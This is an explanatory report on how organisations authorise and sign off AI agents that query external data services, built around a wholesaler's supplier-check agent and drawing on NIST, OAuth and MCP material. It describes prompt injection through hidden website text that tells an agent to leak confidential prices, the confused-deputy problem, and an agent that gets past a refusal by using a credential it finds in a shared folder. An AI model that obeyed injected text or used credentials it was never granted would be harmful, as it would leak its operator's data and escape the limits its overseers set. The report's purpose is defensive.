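# Authorisation and sign-off for AI agents that query external data in production

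## Being able to connect and being allowed to

In computer security, authorisation determines what an identified person or program may do. When an organisation's software queries data that someone else holds, authorisation involves staff reviews, technical limits on the connection and records of what the software did. Organisations developed these controls for programs whose behaviour a developer had fixed in advance. They now have to decide how the same controls should apply to AI agents, in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps such as calls to tools and data services.

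A wholesaler with 2,000 suppliers might run a program every night that reads each supplier's company number from the purchasing database, sends it to a commercial company-records service and stores the answer: the company's registered name, whether it is still trading, who its directors are and when it last filed accounts. The records service is an external source, meaning a live data service or website that another organisation runs. The company that runs the service is the source owner, and it sets the terms of use. The program runs in production, meaning the live environment where it handles real data and its actions have real effects.

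The wholesaler then replaces the program with an agent and gives it the goal of finding suppliers that may fail to deliver. The agent chooses which suppliers to check, which sources to use and what to ask. It might skip a supplier that filed accounts last week, look up the parent company of another, read a third supplier's website and search the news with a question in plain words. The old program would have missed a failing parent company, because nobody had written a query for one. The agent's freedom to choose its own queries is a good reason to make the change, but it also creates the difficulty with permission.

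### Four separate facts

Whether the agent may query the records service depends on four facts, and a different party settles each of them.

| Fact | Who settles it | Evidence | When the agent replaces the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network permits the connection | The wholesaler's network administrators | A test connection succeeds | Stays the same |
| The credential works | The records service's access system | The service returns data | Stays the same if the agent inherits the credential |
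| The wholesaler has authorised the use | An accountable manager | A recorded decision | Needs a fresh decision, since the old one covered a fixed query |
| The source owner has agreed | The records company | A contract or terms of use | Depends on whether the terms cover an agent's queries |

A program's ability to connect to a data source often doesn't match its permission to use it. A developer's test credential may keep working in production even though no manager approved that use. The firewall may allow traffic to the records service only because the credit-control department has its own subscription. A program can also have permission but be unable to connect, as when the wholesaler and the records company have both agreed but an administrator forgot the firewall rule. The program then stops, and somebody fixes it. But when only the permission is missing, the query still returns data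 and the technical logs look normal.

In their research survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the same distinction between the tools an agent can invoke and the actions it is permitted to take. They add that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. For instance, permission to read the purchasing database does not allow the agent to send what it finds to the records service.

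### Authentication, authorisation and sign-off

Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request. Authorisation means deciding what an authenticated person or system may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), an early tutorial on the subject, gives similar definitions. The records service authenticates the wholesaler's program by checking its credential. It authorises the program to look up single companies but not to download the whole register.

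"Authorisation" has both a technical and a managerial sense. *Security Authorization*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as permission for a system to use a resource, and also as a senior official's decision to let a system operate, explicitly accepting the risk. This report calls the second kind of decision "sign-off": the organisation's recorded decision, made by someone accountable, that a system may use a source in production. The separate term helps because an engineer who says the agent "is authorised" may mean only that the records service accepted its credential. Sign-off normally comes at the end of a review process.

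A grant is a recorded permission for a named person or system, with a scope, conditions and an end date. The wholesaler's grant might let the supplier-check agent look up current suppliers by company number, up to 3,000 times a night, until 30 June. An approval is an explicit yes, from a person or a designated reviewer, to one action or to a wider grant. If the agent proposes to buy a detailed credit report, which the grant does not cover, the purchasing manager can approve that one purchase. As Zhou and Zhang note, organisational policy limits any grant a user makes. A buyer cannot give the agent access that the wholesaler forbids to everyone.

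An access token is a short-lived digital credential that lets a program call a service within stated limits. Without tokens, a program that needs someone's data has to hold that person's password, which gives it far more access than it needs, and the owner cannot cut off one program without changing the password for all of them. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of a widely used standard for tokens, explains that tokens are also efficient, because an authorisation server applies the access policies once, when it issues the token, and the data service then only has to validate it. A successful call therefore shows that the request was within the token's scope, but not that anyone at the wholesaler had considered that particular request.

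The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data sources. The records company, or the wholesaler itself, can run an MCP server that offers a tool such as "look up a company", and any compatible agent can then call it. Authorisation is optional in MCP. MCP's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the standard that covers access over the web, requires an agent's software to send a token with every request and the server to reject tokens meant for any other service. It also recommends that the software ask only for the scopes it needs. The wider specification requires the user's consent before any tool runs, but the protocol cannot enforce this, so the developers who build applications on it have to.

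### Why reading can do harm

A read-only call changes nothing on the system it reaches. Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can label their tools as read-only, and software may skip the confirmation step for tools with that label. The protocol's maintainers (2026) warn that an untrustworthy server can put the label on a tool that deletes files. Even an accurate label leaves out much of what the wholesaler should care about.

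Every query gives information to the source. The nightly batch of company numbers is effectively the wholesaler's supplier list, which would be useful to a competitor. The fixed program always sends that list in the same form, so a reviewer can assess the disclosure once. An agent might instead ask whether a packaging supplier is likely to become insolvent before a £400,000 order arrives in March. That question reveals the order's size and timing, and the wholesaler's doubts about the supplier.

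The answer to a query also carries risks. A stale entry could show a healthy supplier as dissolved, and an agent that can suspend orders might act on it. The answer could also contain text written to steer the agent. The MCP maintainers therefore advise treating anything that counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

They also cite the "lethal trifecta" of Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security. It consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three is open to data theft, because anyone who controls some of the untrusted content may be able to make the agent send out the private data. The supplier-check agent meets all three conditions even though it has no permission to change any records. It reads the purchasing database and outside pages, and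 each query it makes is a message to an outside party.

Calls may also cost money and create legal duties. A service that charges per lookup will also charge for the agent's mistaken and repeated lookups. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint 2026 guidance from six security agencies in five countries, includes a scenario in which a small coordination flaw makes agents replan repeatedly, multiplying tool calls until they strain the system. Directors' names and addresses are personal data in many countries, and storing them may legally oblige the wholesaler to justify keeping them, protect them and eventually delete them.

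### Least privilege, the confused deputy and prompt injection

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of their eight design principles because it limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs that investigators must examine after a misuse. The principle is easy to apply to the nightly program, which needs to read one column of the purchasing database, look up companies by number and write to the few fields that hold the answers. It does not need access to prices or bank details, or permission to order paid reports.

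The access the agent needs depends on the plan it adopts. If it checks suppliers through the records service alone, it needs only company numbers. If it decides to use an outside risk-scoring service, it may also need payment histories, and that plan will require all of those permissions even though a less intrusive plan would have been enough. The wholesaler can refuse such access in advance and lose some useful checks, or allow it and lose much of the protection that least privilege offers.

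A confused deputy is a program that someone else causes to misuse its legitimate authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. When a user named that file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing data. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory, and had no way to keep them apart. Hardy proposed giving the program a single object that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it, so that a user cannot name a file without having the right to use it.

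The same thing could happen at the wholesaler without any attacker. A sales clerk who isn't allowed to see purchase prices asks the agent whether a supplier is sound and tells it to include anything useful. The agent can read the purchasing records, and its summary includes the prices. The six agencies describe a more serious hypothetical case, in which a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and, through the mechanism Hardy described, uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. Because these actions take place under a trusted identity, they look legitimate in the logs and are detected late.

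Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose a supplier adds a line to its website, in type too faint to notice, telling any AI system to rate the company as sound and then open a page on the same site, with the prices the wholesaler pays rival suppliers written into the page's address. An agent that complied would disclose those confidential prices by requesting the page. Researchers have demonstrated an attack of this general kind using a malicious calendar entry, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code. Prompt injection can thus produce a confused deputy, because the agent uses the wholesaler's authority to carry out an outsider's instruction.

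### What changes when an agent chooses the queries

The nightly program has some of these problems too, since it discloses the supplier list and can store a false record. But whoever signs it off can read the code and see every query it will make. With the agent, that person sees a goal, a set of tools and perhaps some test runs. Test runs are weaker evidence for an agent than for ordinary software because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out, the same prompt can lead an agent to different actions on different occasions. They also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

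Outside text also has more influence on the agent than on the fixed nightly program. If a company's registered name contained a sentence of instructions, the program would copy it into the name field like any other text, but the agent might obey it. An unreliable source is mainly a data quality problem for the program, while for the agent it can also affect which query comes next and what that query contains.

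The agent also makes calls faster than a person can review them. If it makes five calls for each of 2,000 suppliers in a night, a person who spent thirty seconds on each of those 10,000 calls would need about 83 hours to review them. The wholesaler could have staff approve only the unusual calls, but then software would have to pick those out.

There are four main views on how to extend existing controls to agents. One is to manage agents through the identity provider, the central service through which an organisation's staff and software sign in. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply. The six agencies take the more restrictive position that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive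 tasks, with people approving the important steps. Supporters of an automated reviewer would have a separate model, instead of a person, allow or block the agent's proposed actions, since a model can keep up with the volume. The fixed-rules view relies on limits that hold regardless of the model's output, such as allowlists of permitted destinations, isolation from other systems, and information-flow control, which tracks data after an agent reads it and limits where it may go. The Model Context Protocol maintainers share this view and advise developers to keep safety guarantees in deterministic controls.

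## How ordinary software gets permission to query an outside source

An organisation's process for authorising a program to query an outside source normally begins with a written request and ends, perhaps years later, when someone withdraws the access. The process for the wholesaler's nightly supplier check has ten steps, though a small company might settle several of them in one meeting.

Two NIST publications cover most of this process. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5) is a catalogue of numbered safeguards, or controls, for US federal agencies, which other organisations can also adopt. Each organisation must fill in many details itself, such as how often to review an account. A minor release in August 2025 changed none of the requirements used here. *Managing the Security of Information Exchanges* (Special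 Publication 800-47, Revision 1; Dempsey, Pillitteri and Regenscheid, 2021) explains how organisations should plan, set up, maintain and end an exchange of data.

| Step | Who decides at the wholesaler | Failure it should prevent | Main NIST controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request and named owner | Purchasing systems manager | Nobody is responsible for the connection | AC-2 (account management) |
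| 2. Classification of the data | Head of purchasing | Confidential data leaves unnoticed | RA-2 (security categorisation) |
| 3. Specialist reviews | Security, privacy, legal and procurement staff | The requester misses a risk outside their expertise | CA-3 (information exchange), SA-9 (external system services) |
| 4. Decision | Operations director | The requester approves their own request | CA-6 (authorisation), AC-5 (separation of duties) |
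| 5. Credential | Access administrator | The program has too much access, or shares another program's | AC-2, AC-6 (least privilege) |
| 6. Network route | Network administrator | Data goes to the wrong destination | AC-4 (information flow), SC-7 (boundary protection) |
| 7. Release | A second developer | The live code differs from what reviewers approved | CM-3 (change control), CM-4 (impact analyses), CM-5 (access restrictions for change) |
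| 8. Logging | Security team | Misuse leaves no trace | AU-2, AU-3 and AU-6 (audit) |
| 9. Renewal | Operations director | Access outlasts the need for it | AC-2, AC-6(7) (privilege review), CA-3 |
| 10. Withdrawal | The connection's owner | Old credentials and routes keep working | AC-2 |

### From request to decision

The purchasing systems manager writes the request, which gives the program's purpose, the source it will query and the connection's owner. Control AC-2 requires an organisation to assign account managers and to notify them when an account is no longer needed or a user leaves. If the connection has no named owner, the records company may send invoices and security notices to someone who has left the organisation.

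The head of purchasing, who is responsible for the supplier data, then classifies the data that will be sent and received. NIST's scheme has three impact levels, low, moderate and high, based on the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Dempsey and colleagues advise rating the three separately. Because the nightly batch reveals the supplier list, the head of purchasing might rate confidentiality as moderate. Integrity might also be moderate, because a false report that a supplier has dissolved could lead a buyer to cancel an order. Availability is low because missing one night does little harm.

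The rating affects how much paperwork the exchange needs. For a web-based service carrying low-impact information, Dempsey and colleagues suggest a contract and an entry in a tracking system. For moderate-impact information, they add an information exchange agreement, which sets out how each side must protect the data, along with a memorandum of understanding, user agreements and a non-disclosure agreement. For high-impact information, they also add a service-level agreement. They offer all of this as initial guidance. A wholesaler that buys a standard subscription will probably have to accept the records company's own contract, but the wholesaler's lawyers can check whether it covers the same points.

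Four groups of staff then review the proposal:

- Security staff look at how the program encrypts its queries and stores its credential.
- Privacy staff look at the directors' names that will come back, and how long the wholesaler will keep them.
- Legal staff check whether the contract permits automated queries and storage of the answers.
- Procurement staff assess the records company itself, including whether it may reuse the queries or pass them to other firms. Under an optional addition to CA-3, organisations identify such onward exchanges and stop them if they cannot verify the protections.

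The reviewers can also ask for the program to send less data. Dempsey and colleagues recommend exchanging only the data that the purpose requires. If the program needs to send only each supplier's number but also sends its name and annual spending, a reviewer should ask for those extra fields to be removed.

The operations director reads the reviews and approves or rejects the exchange. If the director rejects it, they can list the required changes and a deadline, and the team can then resubmit. CA-6 requires a senior official to authorise a system before it starts operating. AC-5 requires separation of duties, which means that no one person can complete a sensitive task alone. The purchasing systems manager wants the supplier check to go live and may be under pressure to deliver it, and is therefore a poor judge of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For especially sensitive actions,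 NIST offers dual authorisation, in which two people must approve, and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

### Credential, network route and release

After the decision, the access administrator obtains a credential from the records company for this program alone. Using the credit-control department's credential would be quicker, but the records company's logs would then show both uses under one name, and the wholesaler could not cut off the program without also cutting off credit control. NIST warns that shared accounts reduce accountability. AC-6 applies least privilege to software processes as well as people, so the credential should permit only single-company lookups.

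The network administrator opens a route from the program's server to the records service's address. AC-4 governs where information can travel, not who may read it, and SC-7 covers protecting the network's boundary. A narrow route stops a compromised program from sending the supplier list elsewhere. Tarleton State University's version of CA-3 lists host names or addresses, ports, protocols and transfer frequency among the details to record for a connection. An administrator can check a narrow firewall rule against details like these line by line.

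The program itself goes live through change control, the formal process for reviewing, testing, approving and recording changes to a live system. CM-4 requires an analysis of security and privacy effects before the change, and CM-5 restricts who can make it. At the wholesaler, a second developer compares the code with the sign-off to check that it sends only the company number and stops at the call limit. This should reveal, for example, whether the first developer added the supplier's postcode after the privacy review because it improved the matching. Later changes go through the same process, and Dempsey and colleagues advise telling the other organisation about them in writing.

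### Logging, renewal and withdrawal

AU-3 requires audit records to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. For the supplier check, that means an entry for each lookup with the time, the program's identity, the destination and the result. Under AU-2, the security team also has to choose which events to log and explain why they would be enough for an investigation. NIST's examples of loggable events include query parameters, which here are the company numbers. Logging them lets an investigator see what the wholesaler sent, but it creates another copy of the supplier list that needs protection.

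AU-6 requires someone to review the logs. The program makes about 2,000 calls a night, so 9,000 would indicate a fault or a stolen credential. The wholesaler must also decide what happens when logging fails. A missed night matters little, so the wholesaler can stop the program until logging works again.

Once a year, the owner must justify the connection again. AC-6(7) requires periodic review of whether privileges are still necessary, and CA-3 requires periodic review of exchange agreements. The operations director asks whether buyers still use the results, whether the contract has changed and whether the program still needs every field. This review is much more likely to happen if the grant has an expiry date, because access then ends unless someone renews it.

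To withdraw permission, the wholesaler switches off the program, its access administrator has the records company revoke the credential, its network administrator closes the route, and the system's owner arranges for the deletion of data the wholesaler no longer needs. Dempsey and colleagues recommend giving the other party written notice with reasons and a timetable. If an attack leaves no time for this, the system's owner can cut the connection at once, telephone the other party's emergency contact and send a written explanation later. Dempsey and colleagues also advise naming a deputy in advance, with written criteria for when that person may act.

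### A completed sign-off record

The wholesaler's record for the fixed program might look like this. Its headings draw partly on the agreement templates that Dempsey and colleagues provide.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Nightly supplier check, version 1.4 |
| Source | Company-records service, single-company lookup only |
| Purpose | To tell buyers when a current supplier stops trading, changes directors or files accounts late |
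| Owner | J. Harris, purchasing systems manager; deputy L. Moore |
| Fields sent | Company number |
| Fields stored | Registered name, trading status, directors' names, date of last accounts |
| Classification | Confidentiality moderate, integrity moderate, availability low |
| Call limit | 3,000 a night, between 01:00 and 05:00 |
| Credential and route | Separate credential for this program; one server to one address |
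| Agreement | Subscription contract, with a clause against reuse of queries |
| Retention | Directors' names deleted 90 days after a supplier leaves |
| Reviews | Security, privacy, legal and procurement, all complete by 24 June 2026 |
| Decision | Approved by the operations director, 1 July 2026 |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027 |
| Conditions that reopen the review | A new field, source or use of the answers; a change in the records company's terms; a security incident at either company; replacement of the fixed program with software that chooses its own queries |

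The purpose and the conditions deserve the most care. "Supplier risk management" would be too broad a purpose because it could cover almost any query about any company. The review has to reopen when the answers are put to a new use, even if the queries stay the same. For example, if the wholesaler began suspending orders automatically whenever the service reported a dissolved company, an error in the records would do more harm than was assumed when the integrity rating was set.

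### Emergency access and Zero Touch Prod

Sometimes the full process is too slow. Suppose a large packaging supplier collapses on a Friday evening and the wholesaler needs to check 60 possible replacements in a foreign register it has never used. Dempsey and colleagues allow an emergency exchange before the usual reviews, but the people responsible must at least document what information they exchanged, why, and who took part. Both organisations then review the exchange as soon as practical. If it will recur, they must complete the normal process.

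NIST likewise accepts that activating an emergency account may bypass normal authorisation, and offers the option of removing such accounts automatically after a set period. At the wholesaler, a manager on call could open an account that expires after four hours, which would alert the security team. Without the expiry and the later review, staff could easily use emergency accounts to avoid every other step.

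*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes a stricter approach to production access at Google. Engineers make all production changes through automation, safe proxies or audited emergency access. A safe proxy is a service that checks an engineer's commands before passing them to the live system. The approach is meant to guard against deliberate outages as well as mistakes, such as when an engineer tries to shut down a service in a group of machines that has no users at the time, but mistypes the group's name and shuts down one that does. Google presents the approach as its goal for routine maintenance, and calls the controls that remove people's direct access "No Persons".

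Under this arrangement, a developer at the wholesaler who wanted to raise the call limit would edit a settings file, a colleague would review the edit, and an automated system would check it against the sign-off record before installing it. The developer would never hold the production credential, so the credential could not end up in a test script. The arrangement would give the automated system considerable power, so the wholesaler would have to control changes to that system at least as strictly as changes to the settings file.

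### Evidence on outside approval

Most of these steps rest on professional judgement, but researchers have studied one part of the process, the approval of software changes by people outside the development team. The best-known work comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google programme whose researchers survey software professionals about their own organisations' practices and results, then look for statistical associations between the two.

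DORA's *Streamlining change approval* summarises the finding in its 2019 report that approval by a change advisory board or a senior manager outside the team had a negative effect on software delivery performance. The researchers found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in production. An earlier book from the same research, *Accelerate* (2018) by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, reports in a passage quoted by the software vendor Kosli that outside approval correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the change fail rate. According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. That category reflects speed as well as stability, so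 the figure doesn't mean that their changes failed 2.6 times as often.

DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches, and it reports that its data support this. But a survey like this cannot rule out that the cause runs the other way. An organisation with old, fragile systems may both release slowly and set up a board because of past failures.

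Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a compatible result from a separate survey. Effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, but sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability, business results or failure rates. Review itself may be less of a problem than reviewing every change, because a board that sees every trivial change has little time for the dangerous ones.

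High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority of about a million production changes. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they considered, and some firms' boards rejected none in 2019. The high approval rates may mean that boards gave the changes little thought, or that teams fixed or dropped weak proposals before the meeting.

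Regulated firms reply that they cannot simply abolish outside approval. ServiceNow, which sells change-management software, says that separating development and operations teams is a core requirement of firms' controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts. However, it rejects the common belief that a central board must therefore approve every change. DORA argues that peer review can satisfy the requirement if someone other than the author approves each change and the development platform records the approval. This addresses the concern that one person could control a change from start to finish, but it does not cover everything in AC-5, which also calls for separating the people who administer access from those who administer audits.

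The research supports having a second developer, rather than a monthly board, approve routine changes to the wholesaler's supplier check. It offers little guidance on whether the operations director should approve the connection itself, because the change fail rate measures broken services, and a program can disclose the supplier list every night without breaking anything. DORA keeps a role for senior sign-off on decisions that involve business risk, and sending confidential data to another company involves such risk.

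### Assumptions that an agent breaks

The sign-off record depends on someone listing and classifying the fields that the program will send. The head of purchasing can classify a company number in advance, but not a question that the agent has not yet written.

The process also handles one source at a time, whereas an agent may find a useful new source halfway through a task. Some of these sources would not trigger a review at all. Dempsey and colleagues exclude people's ordinary browsing of public websites from their guidance, since public information may not need protection. This exclusion is sensible when a buyer reads a supplier's home page, but less so when an agent does, because the page could contain a prompt injection.

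Change control relies on a program behaving the same way until someone changes it. An agent's behaviour can shift when the supplier of its language model updates the model, even if nobody at the wholesaler has changed anything. A developer would not submit such an update for review unless the wholesaler fixed the model version and treated each update as a change.

The nightly program runs on a timer without user requests, whereas an agent may take requests from many employees with different rights. NIST warns, in an optional control under AC-6, that software running with more privileges than its users may indirectly give them those privileges. The sales clerk in the earlier example obtained purchase prices this way. The agent's credential therefore cannot be used to decide what each employee is allowed to learn through it.

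Monitoring and renewal are also harder with an agent. A jump from 2,000 calls to 9,000 clearly indicates a fault in the fixed program, but an agent might have good reason to make that many calls in the week a major supplier fails. An unused permission is normally a good candidate for removal at renewal, but an agent may not have used it only because the rare case that needs it did not arise that year.

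## The case for managing agents through the company's identity system

Nobody can list an agent's queries in advance, but much of sign-off does not require that. The supplier-check agent can still have a named owner, its own credential, an expiry date and an administrator who can switch it off. The wholesaler already manages its employees' access in a similar way. When a buyer joins, an administrator creates an account in the identity provider and adds it to the purchasing group, which determines the systems the buyer can use. When the buyer leaves, the administrator disables that one account. Supporters of the identity view want companies to register, limit, review and remove agents through the same system.

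A separate register of agents would need its own administrators and its own links to every tool and database, and someone would have to keep it consistent with the staff accounts. The personnel department reports when an employee leaves, but nobody may notice when a team stops using an agent, so each agent's entry in the identity system needs an expiry date. The wholesaler should also review an agent when its owner leaves.

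### Old mistakes with new software

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, makes this argument most fully. It says that companies rushing to deploy agents are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate. Employees give agents their own passwords, and developers give agents API keys, which are fixed secret strings that a program sends with each call. An API key typically gives access to a whole service and works for anyone who copies it, and developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

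OAuth's short-lived, limited tokens already provide much of the remedy. Another standard, DPoP, ties a token to a secret key that the client keeps, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. NIST (2026) has since finalised guidelines on preventing token theft.

The post also argues that agents make existing weaknesses more dangerous. An agent may try several routes to its goal, and even one with strictly limited access may find a forgotten credential and use it. Suppose a developer at the wholesaler once left a key to a credit-scoring service in a shared folder. The nightly program would never have looked there. If the records service refused an agent's request, the agent might search the folder, find the key and use it to continue. Limiting the agent's own account would not prevent this, so the wholesaler has to clean up credentials across the company.

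Even the six security agencies that advise keeping agents to low-risk work recommend treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges, according to the trade publication Enterprise Security Tech.

### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can sign in with a user's account, act for a user under its own identity, or act alone. The choice affects what the agent can access and whom the wholesaler can hold responsible.

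| Arrangement | Limit on the agent | Who appears in the logs | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows a buyer's account | Everything the buyer may do | The buyer | Change the buyer's credentials |
| Acts for a buyer under its own identity | Only what both the buyer and the agent may do | The buyer and the agent | Withdraw the agent's grant |
| Acts alone | The agent's own grant | The agent | Disable the agent's account |

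Borrowing a buyer's access is the quickest option to set up. The buyer types a password into the agent's settings, or runs the agent on a laptop where it inherits the buyer's access. If the buyer can change suppliers' bank details, so can the agent, although it never needs to do this to check suppliers. If a payment then goes to the wrong account because a supplier's details were changed, the log shows the buyer's name whether the buyer or the agent made the change, so the wholesaler can't tell which of them did it. NIST objects to shared credentials for this reason, particularly in finance and health care, where an organisation may need to prove who took an action in a way that person cannot plausibly deny. For agents that must run on an employee's own machine, NIST suggests a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the files and systems the agent can access.

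Delegation means that an agent acts for a user under its own identity. The systems it calls should allow only what both the agent's and the user's permissions cover. Suppose the agent may read supplier names, delivery dates and purchase prices, while a sales clerk may see only names and delivery dates. When the clerk asks about a supplier, the agent can read the name and dates but not the prices. A buyer who asks the same question gets the prices as well. The agent still cannot change bank details for the buyer, because its own permissions don't include that. Delegation would therefore prevent the leak of prices to the clerk described earlier, but only if the purchasing database receives the clerk's identity along with the agent's.

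An agent that acts alone suits the overnight check, which no employee requests. Its limits are easy to inspect because one grant sets them all. The registered owner is responsible for what it does. The wholesaler should avoid letting staff put questions to an agent that runs this way, since each of them would gain its full access. It could register the same software twice, once for the overnight check and once for daytime requests under delegation.

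Agents can also delegate to other agents. If the supplier-check agent creates a subagent to search the news, the subagent needs the supplier's name but no access to the purchasing database. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, is meant to pass information about the original request from agent to agent, so that each has narrower permissions than the one before it.

### What the register should identify

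Registering agents also requires deciding what counts as one agent. Flanagan (2026) notes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, which reports on discussions at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that specialists have often been imprecise about the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. For the wholesaler, "the supplier-check agent" might mean the software it bought, its own configured version or the run that began at 1 a.m. on Tuesday.

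The wholesaler needs to know about all of these for different purposes. An owner can take responsibility for the configured version, but an investigator wants to know which run sent a query. The wholesaler could register the configured version once and give each run a short-lived credential that points back to it. SpruceID (2026), an identity company that commented on NIST's proposal, recommended that every working agent have a unique identifier within its environment. SpruceID also proposed attaching the agent's credentials and permitted capabilities to that environment, much as companies now allocate storage and network access to a program.

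Identifying an agent in more detail can expose more about the person behind it. Flanagan warns that services could link a person's activities through shared identifiers, and that information about an agent's purpose could reveal the person's constraints and plans. The records company needs to know that the wholesaler has authorised a lookup, but not the name of the buyer who is worried about a particular supplier. The wholesaler can keep that name in its own logs and send an identifier that means nothing to other services, provided the records company accepts this.

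### NIST's proposal and the response

In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed to test how far existing standards can handle these problems. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products, would run the project and publish a practice guide with details of what it built. The paper names five areas to explore:

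- telling agents apart from people
- granting and enforcing access
- linking an agent to the user it acts for
- logging what each agent does
- tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from

The proposed project covers agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources. This scope suits the wholesaler, which runs its own agent, better than it suits the records company, which would receive calls from many customers' agents.

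The paper lists six standards and specifications for the project to consider. The last column here applies each of them to the wholesaler.

| Standard | What it does | Possible use for the supplier check |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connects agents to tools and data | Offers the agent a company lookup tool |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issue and deliver access tokens | Limit a token to single-company lookups |
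| OpenID Connect | Conveys who has signed in | Identifies the buyer who asked for a check |
| SPIFFE, with its software SPIRE | Gives running programs cryptographic identities | Proves that a call came from the agent's own process |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Removes the agent's accounts when the wholesaler retires it |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decides access from attributes of users and data, and can update rules after an event | Closes a supplier's file to the agent when a legal dispute begins |

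SCIM handles accounts but does not authenticate anyone or authorise a call, and MCP relies on OAuth for authorisation, so a company would need to combine several of these standards. Booth and colleagues also plan to apply NIST's guidance on digital identity, tokens and zero trust, a security approach in which a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the company's network.

Booth and colleagues ask readers several questions that an identity provider's usual rules about groups and roles do not settle. They ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task. They also ask how to rate the sensitivity of combined data and how to decide whether the user may see it. For example, a buyer may have permission to see a supplier's late deliveries, its payment history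 and a news report about its bank, but the agent's summary of all three might be more sensitive than any of them. Their other questions are how an agent could convey the intent of an action, how to make its logs resistant to tampering, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection.

SpruceID offered a partial answer on least privilege. An agent that needs more access than it has would send a request to a person or another authorised agent, with enough context for the recipient to judge it later without having followed the task. The supplier-check agent could start with access to company numbers and request one supplier's payment history only when it found a reason to. This keeps the standing grant small but moves the difficulty to whoever answers the requests. The NIST post warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

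The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November talk by a NIST co-author of the paper. The August post took its topics from those comments and from other discussions with industry: shared credentials, long-lived keys, broad access, agents on local user accounts and excessive reliance on human approval. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

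NIST has not yet settled what it will build. In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's project web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described the project as "potential", with a draft project description to come, although the listing for Galluzzo's talk calls it "planned". The page, which now uses "SI" (for "super intelligence") in place of "AI", announced a summary of the comments and invited further feedback on a rolling basis. The large response indicates demand for guidance, but it does not show that the proposed combination of standards works for agents, which the demonstration would be meant to test.

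### Enterprise-Managed Authorization step by step

MCP's designers already have a version of the identity approach in use. In MCP's standard arrangement, each employee must authorise each server separately. If the wholesaler connected 40 buyers' agents to 12 servers, the buyers would have to give 480 authorisations. According to the MCP team's announcement, repeated consent prompts are among the biggest difficulties companies report, and security staff cannot apply a consistent policy because access depends on what each employee happened to approve. An employee could also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

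Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to MCP that became stable on 18 June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider. If the records company supported it, a buyer's agent would get access as follows:

1. The wholesaler's administrator enables the records server for the purchasing group and limits the access to single-company lookups. The policy can take account of an employee's group and role and of other conditions on access.
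2. A buyer signs in, through the identity provider, to the client, which is the application that runs the agent.
3. When the agent needs the records server, the client asks the identity provider for access. The identity provider checks the administrator's policy and issues a signed assertion, a digital statement that identifies the buyer and the client. The signature lets the recipient verify who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it.
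4. The client sends the assertion to the authorisation server that protects the records server. The authorisation server validates it and issues its own access token, with its own limits.
5. The client sends the token with each call, and the records server checks the token before it runs the lookup.
6. To withdraw access, the administrator removes the buyer from the group or disables the connection for everyone. The identity provider then issues no more assertions, and access ends when the current token expires.

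The buyer never sees a consent screen for the records server. The administrator grants and withdraws access in one place. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* points out that under individual consent, someone has to track down each grant separately.

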